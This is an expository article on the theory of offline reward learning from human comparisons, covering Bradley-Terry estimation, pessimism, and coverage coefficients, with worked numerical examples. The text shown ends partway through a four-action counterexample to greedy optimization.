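# Coverage conditions and provable guarantees for policies optimized on rewards learned offline

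## Learning a policy from a reward inferred from fixed data

Offline reward learning means inferring a reward function from a fixed dataset of human judgments or expert behaviour. A reward function gives each action a number for how good it is. Developers can then train a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, to score as highly as possible under that function. Some datasets contain comparisons, in which a person chose the better of two options. Others contain demonstrations, which record what an expert did in each situation while carrying out the task.

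The usual example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022. According to Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, developers sample several responses to each prompt from existing models, labellers rank the responses, and the developers fit a reward model to the rankings by maximum likelihood. They then tune the language model against that reward with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In other fields, the reason for staying offline is safety. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that patients, students and customers are hard to simulate, and that letting a half-trained policy experiment on them can do real harm.

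The learned reward is an estimate, so a policy can score well under it and still score badly under the true reward. The theory concerns how large the gap between the two scores can get and which datasets keep it small.

### The decision problem

A contextual bandit is the simplest setting. A state $s$ arrives, with some fixed distribution $\rho$; the agent chooses an action $a$ and earns a reward $r^\star(s,a)$; then the round is over. For a language model the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the reward it earns on average:

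$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r^\star(s,a)\big].$$

If there is only one state, the problem is a multi-armed bandit, and its actions go by the name of arms.

Some tasks take several steps, and early actions change what the agent faces later. Jiang and Xie mention a patient going through a multi-stage treatment and a user in a long conversation with a chatbot. The standard model for these is a Markov decision process (MDP) with horizon $H$, the number of steps. At step $h$ the agent is in state $s_h$, takes action $a_h$, earns $r_h(s_h,a_h)$, which lies between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with distribution $P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)$. The value is now the expected total,

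$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

and setting $H=1$ gives back the contextual bandit.

Write $\pi^\star$ for the best policy and $\hat\pi$ for the one that the learner outputs. The suboptimality of $\hat\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)=J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi).$$

Both values use the true reward, which the learner never sees. A typical guarantee is an upper bound on this quantity that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the dataset and shrinks as the dataset grows. Any other policy can replace $\pi^\star$ as the comparator, the policy against which the learned policy is measured. This matters when the data contain little information about the best policy.

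### From comparisons to a reward estimate

A comparison dataset has $n$ entries $(s^i,a_0^i,a_1^i,y^i)$: a prompt, two responses, and a label $y^i$ that equals 1 if the labeller preferred $a_1^i$ and 0 otherwise. The responses come from a reference policy, here the policy that generated the data. To get from labels to rewards, one needs an assumption about how people choose, and most of the theory uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

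$$\mathbb{P}(y=1\mid s,a_0,a_1)=\frac{e^{r^\star(s,a_1)}}{e^{r^\star(s,a_0)}+e^{r^\star(s,a_1)}}=\sigma\big(r^\star(s,a_1)-r^\star(s,a_0)\big),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function. With equal rewards the labeller picks at random. With a reward advantage of 1 the better response wins about 73% of the time, and with an advantage of 3 about 95%. When labellers compare whole trajectories of an MDP from the same starting state, the sum of rewards along each trajectory takes the place of the single reward.

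The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the reward function, within some class $\mathcal{R}$ chosen in advance, that makes the recorded labels most probable:

$$\hat r\in\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\Big((2y^i-1)\big(r(s^i,a_1^i)-r(s^i,a_0^i)\big)\Big).$$

The factor $2y^i-1$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and sets the sign of the difference so that the preferred response always comes first. Most results also assume realizability, meaning that the true reward lies in $\mathcal{R}$. Zhu and colleagues work mainly with linear rewards, $r_\theta(s,a)=\langle\theta,\phi(s,a)\rangle$, where $\phi$ is a known list of features. For a language model, they take $\phi$ to be the network's representation just before its last layer.

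The greedy policy then takes the estimate at face value:

$$\hat\pi(s)=\arg\max_a \hat r(s,a).$$

In an MDP it is the policy with the highest total estimated reward.

The formula for the Bradley-Terry model contains the rewards only through their difference. Suppose that one adds a number $c(s)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $s$, possibly a different number for each prompt. Then

$$\big(r(s,a_1)+c(s)\big)-\big(r(s,a_0)+c(s)\big)=r(s,a_1)-r(s,a_0),$$

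so every choice probability stays the same, and so does the likelihood of any dataset that labellers could produce. A million more labels would not reveal $c$. For choosing a policy this is harmless. The shift raises the value of every policy by the same amount, $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[c(s)]$, which cancels in the suboptimality. Zhu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by convention, requiring the entries of $\theta$ to sum to zero.

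Adding a constant to rewards can matter when the comparisons fall into separate groups. Suppose some responses to a prompt are in English and some in French, and labellers only compared responses in the same language. Adding 5 to the reward of every French response leaves the likelihood unchanged, but it can change which response the greedy policy chooses. For a multi-armed bandit, Zhu and colleagues state the corresponding condition that the graph linking each pair of arms compared in the data must be connected. The data can determine the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward turns a 73% preference into an 88% one, but only because the model fixes how noisy labellers are. In practice, developers may divide the rewards by a temperature parameter, which Zhu and colleagues set to one.

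### Why a small average error is not enough

With enough comparisons the MLE comes close to the true reward differences, on average over the pairs in the dataset. It is tempting to conclude that the greedy policy must then be close to the best one. The conclusion does not follow. To see where it breaks, split the suboptimality in the contextual bandit into three parts:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r^\star(s,\pi^\star(s))-\hat r(s,\pi^\star(s))\big]}_{\text{error at the best policy}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(s,\pi^\star(s))-\hat r(s,\hat\pi(s))\big]}_{\text{at most zero}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(s,\hat\pi(s))-r^\star(s,\hat\pi(s))\big]}_{\text{overestimate at the learned policy}}.$$

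The middle part is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat r$. A constant added to $\hat r$ cancels between the other two parts, so the split also applies to comparison data. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, derive the same split for MDPs. They call the error at the best policy "intrinsic uncertainty" and the overestimate at the learned policy "spurious correlation".

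The two errors differ because the learned policy depends on the dataset and the best policy does not. If the estimate of each action is right on average, the error at the best policy averages out to zero. The learned policy is whichever policy had the highest estimate, and an action can have the highest estimate because it is good or because chance inflated its estimate. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit in which every arm has a true mean of zero and the estimates carry Gaussian noise. The overestimate at the chosen arm is then the maximum of all the noise terms, which for a hundred arms with one unit-variance sample each is about 2.5 in expectation. This causes no loss in that bandit because the arms are equally good, but it would if the rarely sampled arms were worse than the others.

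An average over the data does not reveal this, since it gives little weight to rare actions. Suppose that an action makes up one entry in a thousand and that its estimate is too high by 0.9. It adds only $0.81/1000=0.00081$ to the mean squared error, but the value of a policy that always takes the action is overestimated by the full 0.9. Jiang and Xie give the general inequality that the mean squared error under a policy is at most the mean squared error on the data times the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action and how often the data contain it. In the example that ratio is 1,000. A bound on the ratio for the greedy policy has to allow for every policy that might have the highest estimated value, so coverage coefficients, which measure such ratios, play a large part in the theory.

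Longer horizons make coverage harder, because the dataset must include every state and action often enough at every step. Che (2025) notes in *A Tutorial* that even where the data cover the best policy well, an agent can deviate from that policy and take actions whose values the data hardly constrain.

### A bandit with a hundred rare arms

The problem also arises in an ordinary bandit, where the learner observes rewards directly instead of inferring them from preferences. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1. One arm has mean 0.5, and the dataset contains 1,000 pulls of it. Another 100 arms each have mean 0.1 and only one pull.

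The good arm's sample average will be very near 0.5. Each rare arm shows either 0 or 1, and the probability that at least one of them shows a 1 is

$$1-0.9^{100}\approx 0.99997.$$

On average, about ten of the rare arms will return a reward of 1 on their single pull. The greedy rule picks one of these arms because its estimated reward is 1, while the good arm's is about 0.5, and it loses 0.4 per round as a result. Yet the root-mean-square error over the dataset is only about 0.09. If the dataset held a million pulls of the good arm and still one of each rare arm, that error would fall to about 0.003, but the greedy rule would still lose 0.4 per round.

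The repair is to score each arm by a lower confidence bound, the lowest mean reward that is still plausible given the data. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use the rule

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\;\hat r(a)-b(a),\qquad b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $N(a)$ is the number of pulls of arm $a$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of arms. The penalty $b(a)$ comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its mean. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every arm's estimate is within $b(a)$ of the truth at once.

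Here $|\mathcal{A}|=101$. With $\delta=0.05$ the penalties are as follows.

| Arm | Pulls | Estimate | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good arm | 1,000 | about 0.5 | 0.064 | about 0.44 |
| Rare arm that showed a 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.04 | −1.04 |
| Rare arm that showed a 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.04 | −2.04 |

The rule picks the good arm by a wide margin. A bad arm whose every pull returned 1 would need 14 pulls to overtake it, and an arm of mean 0.1 returns 14 straight 1s with probability $10^{-14}$.

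The general argument takes one line. Write $r^-(a)=\hat r(a)-b(a)$ for the lower bound, and suppose that all the confidence intervals hold. Then

$$r(a^\star)-r(\hat a)\;\le\; r(a^\star)-r^-(\hat a)\;\le\; r(a^\star)-r^-(a^\star)\;\le\; 2\,b(a^\star).$$

The first step holds because $r^-(\hat a)$ is at most the true mean of $\hat a$, and the second because $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound. The final expression contains only the best arm's penalty, which the rare arms affect only through the logarithm of the number of arms. A similar bound for the greedy rule would contain the largest penalty of any arm, here 2.04, which would make it useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

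If one of the rare arms really had mean 0.9, the pessimistic rule would almost certainly still pass it over, and lose 0.4. This loss is consistent with the bound, since $b(a^\star)$ would then be 2.04. The guarantee still holds with the well-sampled arm as comparator, so the rule does nearly as well as any arm that the data cover.

### Where the pessimism principle comes from

Pessimism entered the theory through offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards. Jin and colleagues credit earlier theoretical work and several groups that had practical success in 2020 with methods that lower the estimated value of poorly covered states and actions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step of an MDP. At each step it estimates the value of every action, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ large enough to bound the estimation error with high probability,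 and chooses the action with the highest resulting value. Algorithms that explore online add the same kind of term as a bonus, to encourage the agent to try what it has not tried. When the penalty bounds the estimation error, the suboptimality of the pessimistic policy is at most $2\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)]$, where the expectation is only over trajectories of the optimal policy. For MDPs whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than factors of the dimension and the horizon.

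Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the loss in terms of how often the best action appears in the data. If its share is at least $1/C$, the pessimistic lower-confidence-bound rule loses at most on the order of $\sqrt{C\log(2N|\mathcal{A}|)/N}$ after $N$ pulls in total. They show that the greedy rule has no such guarantee, because for every $N\ge 500$ there is a bandit in which it suffers a constant expected loss even though the best arm gets over 90% of the pulls in expectation. When the best arm is known to get more than half the pulls, choosing the most-pulled arm has an error that falls exponentially in $N$. They also found that no single setting of the penalty makes the pessimistic rule optimal both in that case and when the best arm is rarer.

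Zhu and colleagues applied pessimism to rewards inferred from comparisons and proved that, in this setting, the greedy policy under the maximum likelihood reward estimate can fail at any sample size. The penalty is harder to define here because each observation involves a pair of arms, so it can't be based on a separate count for each arm. A thousand comparisons between two arms measure the gap between them very precisely but contain no information about how either compares with a third.

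## Measuring how well a dataset covers a policy

A coverage coefficient bounds the ratio of the error in a policy's estimated value to the reward model's average error on the data. It also determines how much data a guarantee requires. The squared error of a reward estimate typically shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. If the coefficient multiplies that squared error, a policy whose coefficient is 100 times larger needs about 100 times as many comparisons to guarantee the same accuracy.

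Several coefficients measure coverage. The simplest depend only on how often two policies give each response. Others also depend on the reward class, because data on one response can contain information about another.

### Density ratios

Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference policy, here the one that generated the data. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, use the worst-case density ratio,

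$$C_\infty^{\pi}=\sup_{s,a}\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

This is large when $\pi$ often gives a response that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ rarely gives, even if only for one prompt. It is infinite if $\pi$ ever gives a response that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ never gives. It is at least 1 because both policies' probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives the common response with probability 0.9, the occasional response with probability 0.099 and the rare response with probability 0.001. A policy that always gives the occasional response has a ratio of $1/0.099\approx 10.1$, while one that always gives the rare response has a ratio of $1/0.001=1{,}000$. On average, 10,000 samples from the reference policy contain 990 copies of the occasional response and 10 of the rare one.

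Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the average of the ratio instead of its maximum:

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right].$$

An average cannot exceed a maximum, so $C^\pi\le C_\infty^\pi$. With a single prompt, the two are equal for any policy that always gives the same response. $C^\pi$ is smaller when a policy gives badly covered responses only occasionally.

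| Policy | Common | Occasional | Rare | Worst ratio | Averaged ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Always the common response | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| A little more of the rare response | 0.89 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.08 |
| Always the occasional response | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Always the rare response | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The policy in the middle row gives the rare response ten times as often as the reference policy does, so its worst ratio is 10. But it gives that response only once in a hundred answers, so its averaged ratio is barely above 1.

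The averaged ratio is enough to control the error in a policy's value. Let $f(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-r^\star(s,a)$ be the error of the reward model, and suppose for now that it has no unknown offset. Reweighting the average and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|f|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}|f|\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^2\right]\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f^2]}=\sqrt{C^{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f^2]}.$$

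The last step holds because one of the two factors of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ turns an average over the reference policy into an average over $\pi$.

The averaged ratio is also a standard statistical distance in disguise. Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence as

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\right)^2\right].$$

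Expanding the square gives $\tfrac12(C^\pi-2+1)$, so $C^\pi=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Many textbooks leave out the factor $\tfrac12$, which removes the 2 from the identity. The KL divergence, which developers more often use to keep a policy near the reference policy, averages the logarithm of the ratio. For the policy that always gives the rare response, the KL divergence is $\log 1000\approx 6.9$ and the chi-squared divergence is 499.5. Huang and colleagues note that the KL divergence is at most twice the chi-squared divergence and that no such bound holds in the other direction. A small KL divergence therefore does not ensure a small averaged ratio.

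### One policy or every policy

Single-policy coverage means that the comparator policy has a small coefficient. All-policy coverage means that the largest coefficient in the policy class $\Pi$ is small. In the example with three responses, suppose that $\Pi$ contains every policy. No policy can give a response with probability above 1, so the ratio at a response $a$ is at most $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)$. This bound is largest at the rare response, where it equals 1,000, and the averaged ratio has the same maximum.

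This maximum doesn't depend on how good the rare response is. If the best response is the occasional one, the comparator's coefficient is 10.1, but the all-policy coefficient is still 1,000. Other things being equal, an algorithm whose guarantee depends only on the comparator's coefficient needs about a hundredth as much data as one whose guarantee depends on the all-policy coefficient.

Restricting the policy class can lower the all-policy coefficient. If $\Pi$ contains only policies that give the rare response at most 1% of the time, the largest ratio at that response is 10, and the all-policy coefficient falls to 10.1. However, this restriction would exclude the best policy if the rare response were the best one.

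The bandit with a hundred rare arms fits a general pattern that Huang and colleagues describe. Algorithms without pessimism typically need all-policy coverage, while pessimistic ones usually need only single-policy coverage. The reference policy is always a valid comparator for a single-policy guarantee. Its coverage coefficient is 1, so with enough data the learned policy can't be much worse.

### Subtracting a reference point

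A useful coefficient for comparison data measures how well the data determine a policy's advantage over a fixed reference point. Comparisons leave a constant offset in each prompt's rewards undetermined, so a coefficient that measured how well the data determine the reward of a single response would be infinite for every policy.

Zhu and colleagues build this into their coefficient for linear rewards $r_\theta(s,a)=\langle\theta,\phi(s,a)\rangle$. Let $x^i=\phi(s^i,a_1^i)-\phi(s^i,a_0^i)$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and let

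$$\Sigma_{\mathcal D}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x^i (x^i)^\top.$$

If the estimate of $\theta$ is off by a vector $u$, then $u^\top\Sigma_{\mathcal D}u$ is the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences in the dataset. The coverage of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C_{\mathrm{lin}}^\pi=\Big\|(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[\phi(s,\pi(s))]-v\big)\Big\|_2,$$

where $v$ is a reference vector and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. Write $z$ for the vector in the inner brackets, the policy's average features minus $v$. When $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ is invertible and $\lambda=0$, the coefficient equals the largest value of $\langle u,z\rangle/\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma_{\mathcal D}u}$ over all errors $u$. In words, it is the greatest possible error in the policy's advantage over $v$ for each unit of error on the data. It is large when the policy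 differs from $v$ in a direction in which the compared responses hardly differed from each other. The coefficient multiplies the error rather than the squared error, so its square is what compares with a density ratio.

An example from Zhu and colleagues shows what happens without $v$. There is one state and two actions, with features $\phi(a_0)=(1,1)$ and $\phi(a_1)=(1,0)$. Every comparison between them has a feature difference of $(0,1)$ up to sign, so

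$$\Sigma_{\mathcal D}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $v=0$, the squared coefficient of the policy that always takes $a_0$ is $1/\lambda+1/(1+\lambda)$. The coefficient itself is about 10 for $\lambda=0.01$ and about 1,000 for $\lambda=10^{-6}$. It grows without limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. With $v=\phi(a_1)$, subtracting $v$ leaves the vector $(0,1)$, and the squared coefficient is $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is at most 1.

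The problem comes from the first feature, which has the same value for both actions. The comparisons therefore contain no information about its weight, but the choice between the actions doesn't depend on that weight. Subtracting $v$ removes the weight from the calculation. Like any constant shift in reward, the subtraction leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it changes how much uncertainty the coefficient assigns to each policy.

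Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the most common feature vector in the data as $v$. With many prompts, another natural choice is the average feature vector of the reference policy's responses. Any part of the features that depends only on the prompt then cancels.

### The graph of compared responses

When there are finitely many responses to one prompt and each has its own unrelated reward, the feature vector of response $a$ has a 1 in position $a$ and zeros elsewhere. The error on the data becomes

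$$u^\top\Sigma_{\mathcal D}u=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(u_{a_1^i}-u_{a_0^i}\big)^2.$$

Zhu and colleagues point out that $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ is then the Laplacian matrix of a graph whose points are the responses, with a line joining each pair that was compared. The sum above is zero exactly when $u$ has the same value at both ends of every line, that is, when $u$ is constant on each connected part of the graph. If the whole graph is connected, the data can fail to reveal an error only if it adds the same constant to every entry of $\theta$. The convention that these entries sum to zero rules out such errors, so the coefficient is finite even with $\lambda=0$.

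If labellers never compared English responses with French ones, the comparison graph has two separate parts. When $v$ is the feature vector of an English response, the coverage coefficient stays finite for policies that answer in English but goes to infinity as $\lambda$ goes to zero for any policy that answers in French. The reverse holds when $v$ comes from a French response. The choice of $v$ therefore determines which group of policies can have a useful guarantee.

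A connected graph makes coverage finite, but its layout determines how good that coverage is. Suppose there are eleven responses and labellers compare ten pairs of them equally often. If the pairs form a chain, the squared coefficient is 10 between neighbours and adds up to 100 between the two ends. If labellers instead compare each of ten responses with the eleventh, any two of the ten are two steps apart, and the squared coefficient between them is 20. The same number of labels therefore gives one fifth as much information about the ends of the chain as about two responses that share a baseline.

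### Reward classes and whole trajectories

The coefficient of Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extends the same idea to rewards that need not be linear and to comparisons of whole trajectories. In their setting the two trajectories in each comparison come from distributions $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. For a candidate reward $r$ in the class $\mathcal R$, write $f(\tau)=r^\star(\tau)-r(\tau)$ for the amount by which it undervalues a trajectory $\tau$. The coefficient is

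$$C_r^\pi=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\pi,\;\tau^1\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[f(\tau^0)-f(\tau^1)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\mu_0,\;\tau^1\sim\mu_1}\big[(f(\tau^0)-f(\tau^1))^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

Here $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference distribution over trajectories, with the same role as $v$. The numerator is how much $r$ undervalues the comparator policy's advantage over $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the denominator is the typical error of $r$ on the pairs in the data. The coefficient is large when some reward function in the class fits nearly all the comparisons but still badly undervalues that advantage. Removing functions from the class can lower the coefficient but never raise it.

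For linear rewards, Zhan and colleagues show that $C_r^\pi\le C_{\mathrm{lin}}^\pi$ when $v$ is the average feature vector under $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the denominator averages over the recorded pairs. For any reward class, if $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}=\mu_1$, they also show that

$$C_r^\pi\le\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}},\qquad C_{\mathrm{tr}}=\max_\tau\frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{\mu_0(\tau)},$$

where $d^\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that $\pi$ produces the trajectory $\tau$. Only $\mu_0$ has to cover the comparator for this bound. The trajectories from $\mu_1$ could all be the same baseline.

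A tighter bound holds in the contextual bandit when both responses are independent draws from the reference policy and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is that policy too. The mean squared difference in the denominator is then twice the variance of $f$ among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The numerator equals the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-1)f$ under the reference policy, and subtracting the mean of $f$ at each prompt doesn't change it. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

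$$(C_r^\pi)^2\;\le\;D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{C^\pi-1}{2}\;\le\;\frac{C_\infty^\pi-1}{2}.$$

If the reward class contains every function, the first inequality becomes an equality. In the example with three responses, $C_r^\pi$ is then about 2.1 for the policy that always gives the occasional response and about 22.3 for the one that always gives the rare response.

The reference policy has a coefficient of zero but a density ratio of 1. More generally, Zhan and colleagues note that the coefficient is zero for any comparator whose trajectories have the distribution $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and that this happens only with preference data. A policy's advantage over itself is zero under every reward function, so estimating it requires no data. The learner can therefore be guaranteed to do at least as well as $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, although this doesn't make the learning problem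 easy. Because of this guarantee, Zhan and colleagues recommend setting $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to one of the distributions in the data.

With longer trajectories, ratios of trajectory probabilities can become enormous. Most offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards uses a per-step ratio, which compares how often the policy and the data reach each state and action at each step:

$$C_{\mathrm{st}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{0,h}(s,a)}.$$

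Zhan and colleagues prove that there are problems in which $C_{\mathrm{st}}=C$ but $C_{\mathrm{tr}}=C^H$. For example, this happens when the comparator takes the same action at every step and the data contain that action with independent probability $1/C$ at each step. For $C=2$ and ten steps, the per-step ratio is 2 and the per-trajectory ratio is 1,024. In a language model, each token of a response can be treated as a step. If a policy always gives the same 100-token response, and the reference policy would choose each of those tokens half the time, the per-trajectory ratio is $2^{100}\approx 1.3\times10^{30}$. Zhan and colleagues also prove that good per-step coverage is not enough in general when labellers compare whole trajectories.

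### How data on some responses can cover others

Density ratios depend only on probabilities, so they are the same whether the rewards of different responses are unrelated or follow a simple common rule. Zhao and colleagues use a quantity that does depend on such rules. For observed rewards and a reward class $\mathcal R$, it is

$$D^2(s,a)=\sup_{g,h\in\mathcal R}\frac{\big(g(s,a)-h(s,a)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho,\;a'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\big(g(s',a')-h(s',a')\big)^2\big]}.$$

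The quantity $D(s,a)$ measures how far two reward functions can disagree about one action if they nearly agree on the data. The single-policy coefficient is the average of $D^2(s,a)$ under the comparator policy, $D_\pi^2=\mathbb{E}_\pi[D^2(s,a)]$, and the all-policy coefficient is the largest value of $D^2(s,a)$ at any state and action. Because $D(s,a)$ is defined for each action, it can serve directly as the size of a pessimistic penalty. It has a simple form for linear rewards but has to be approximated heuristically for neural networks.

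If every state and action has its own unrelated reward, then $D^2(s,a)=1/(\rho(s)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s))$. Averaging this over the comparator cancels $\rho(s)$ and leaves a sum of density ratios, which puts the coefficients in order:

$$C^\pi\;\le\;C_\infty^\pi\;\le\;D_\pi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\;\le\;|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,C_\infty^\pi.$$

In the example with three responses, the reference policy has $D_\pi^2=3$, although its density ratio is 1. The gap can be much wider. In a construction by Zhao and colleagues with unrelated rewards, $D_\pi^2$ exceeds 500 when there are 101 arms and the comparator's worst ratio is 10.

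The order can reverse when arms share features. Zhao and colleagues describe three arms with features $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The reference policy pulls the $(1,1)$ arm with probability $1/C$ and splits the remaining pulls evenly between the other two. A policy that always pulls the $(1,1)$ arm has a density ratio of $C$, which can be arbitrarily large. But that arm's reward is the sum of the other two rewards. Data that determine those two rewards well also determine their sum, so $D^2$ at the $(1,1)$ arm is at most 16 for any $C$. A direct calculation gives a value just under 4.

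For comparisons, Zhao and colleagues subtract an offset $b(s)$ from $g-h$ in the numerator and replace the denominator with the variance of $g-h$ among responses to the same prompt. Read literally, their formula minimizes over $b$ separately for each action, which makes the whole quantity zero. Their proof uses one offset for all the actions at a prompt, and the definition makes sense only that way. If the offset is the mean of $g-h$ under the reference policy and both responses are drawn from that policy, the quantity is again at least as large as the corresponding coefficient of Zhan and colleagues, because $(C_r^\pi)^2\le\tfrac12D_\pi^2$.

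Whether shared features help with comparisons depends on which differences the labellers saw. Suppose a plain answer has features $(0,0)$. Adding a worked example changes the first feature to 1, and adding a source changes the second to 1. Labellers compare the plain answer, the answer with an example and the answer with a source, with each of the three pairs making up a third of the data. They never see an answer with both additions. A policy that always gives such an answer has an infinite density ratio, but its squared feature-based coefficient is only 6 when $v$ is the plain answer. The coefficient is small because the reward for each addition can be estimated from the comparisons, and the linear model sums the two. This relies on realizability. If people like an example and like a source but find an answer with both too long, the true reward is not in the class and the small coefficient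 is misleading.

If the plain answer is removed from the data, labellers only compare the answer with an example against the answer with a source. Observed rewards for these two answers would still be enough to predict the reward of the combined one, as in the three-armed bandit, but the comparisons determine only the difference between the values of the two additions. Both additions could be valuable or both could be harmful, so the coefficient of the combined answer relative to either compared answer is infinite.

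## Why maximum likelihood followed by greedy optimization can fail

A greedy learner can choose a bad policy even when the dataset covers the best policy well. Zhu and colleagues prove this for comparison data with an example that has one state, four actions and linear rewards.

### The four-action example

Each action has three features, and the true parameter is $\theta^\star=(-1,\;0.1,\;0.9)$.

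| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The third feature is zero for every action, so the third parameter affects no reward. It only makes the entries of $\theta^\star$ sum to zero, as the convention requires. The first feature can represent a factual error, which lowers the reward by 1, and the second a clear layout, which raises it by 0.1. The best action, $a_4$, is then an accurate response with a clear layout.

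The dataset contains $n-1$ comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$, one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$, and none involving $a_4$. Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ contain the error and differ only in layout, so the $n-1$ labels carry information only about $\theta_2$. All the information about $\theta_1$ comes from the comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$.

In that single comparison $a_3$ is better by 1, but labellers are noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry model the labeller prefers $a_2$ with probability

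$$\sigma(-1)=\frac{1}{1+e}\approx 0.269.$$

Suppose that this happens. The log-likelihood is then

$$n_1\log\sigma(\theta_2)+n_2\log\sigma(-\theta_2)+\log\sigma(\theta_1),$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of comparisons between $a_1$ and $a_2$ that each of them won. The parameter $\theta_1$ appears only in the last term, which keeps rising as $\theta_1$ rises, so without a limit the estimate would be infinite. Zhu and colleagues require $\theta$ to have length at most 2. Since its entries sum to zero, this means that

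$$\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2+(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2\le 4.$$

With many labels, $\hat\theta_2$ settles near its true value of 0.1. The largest $\theta_1$ that the limit allows is then about 1.36, but the true $\theta_1$ is −1. A looser limit would increase the error. A penalty on $\theta_1^2$ would shrink the estimate but leave it positive.

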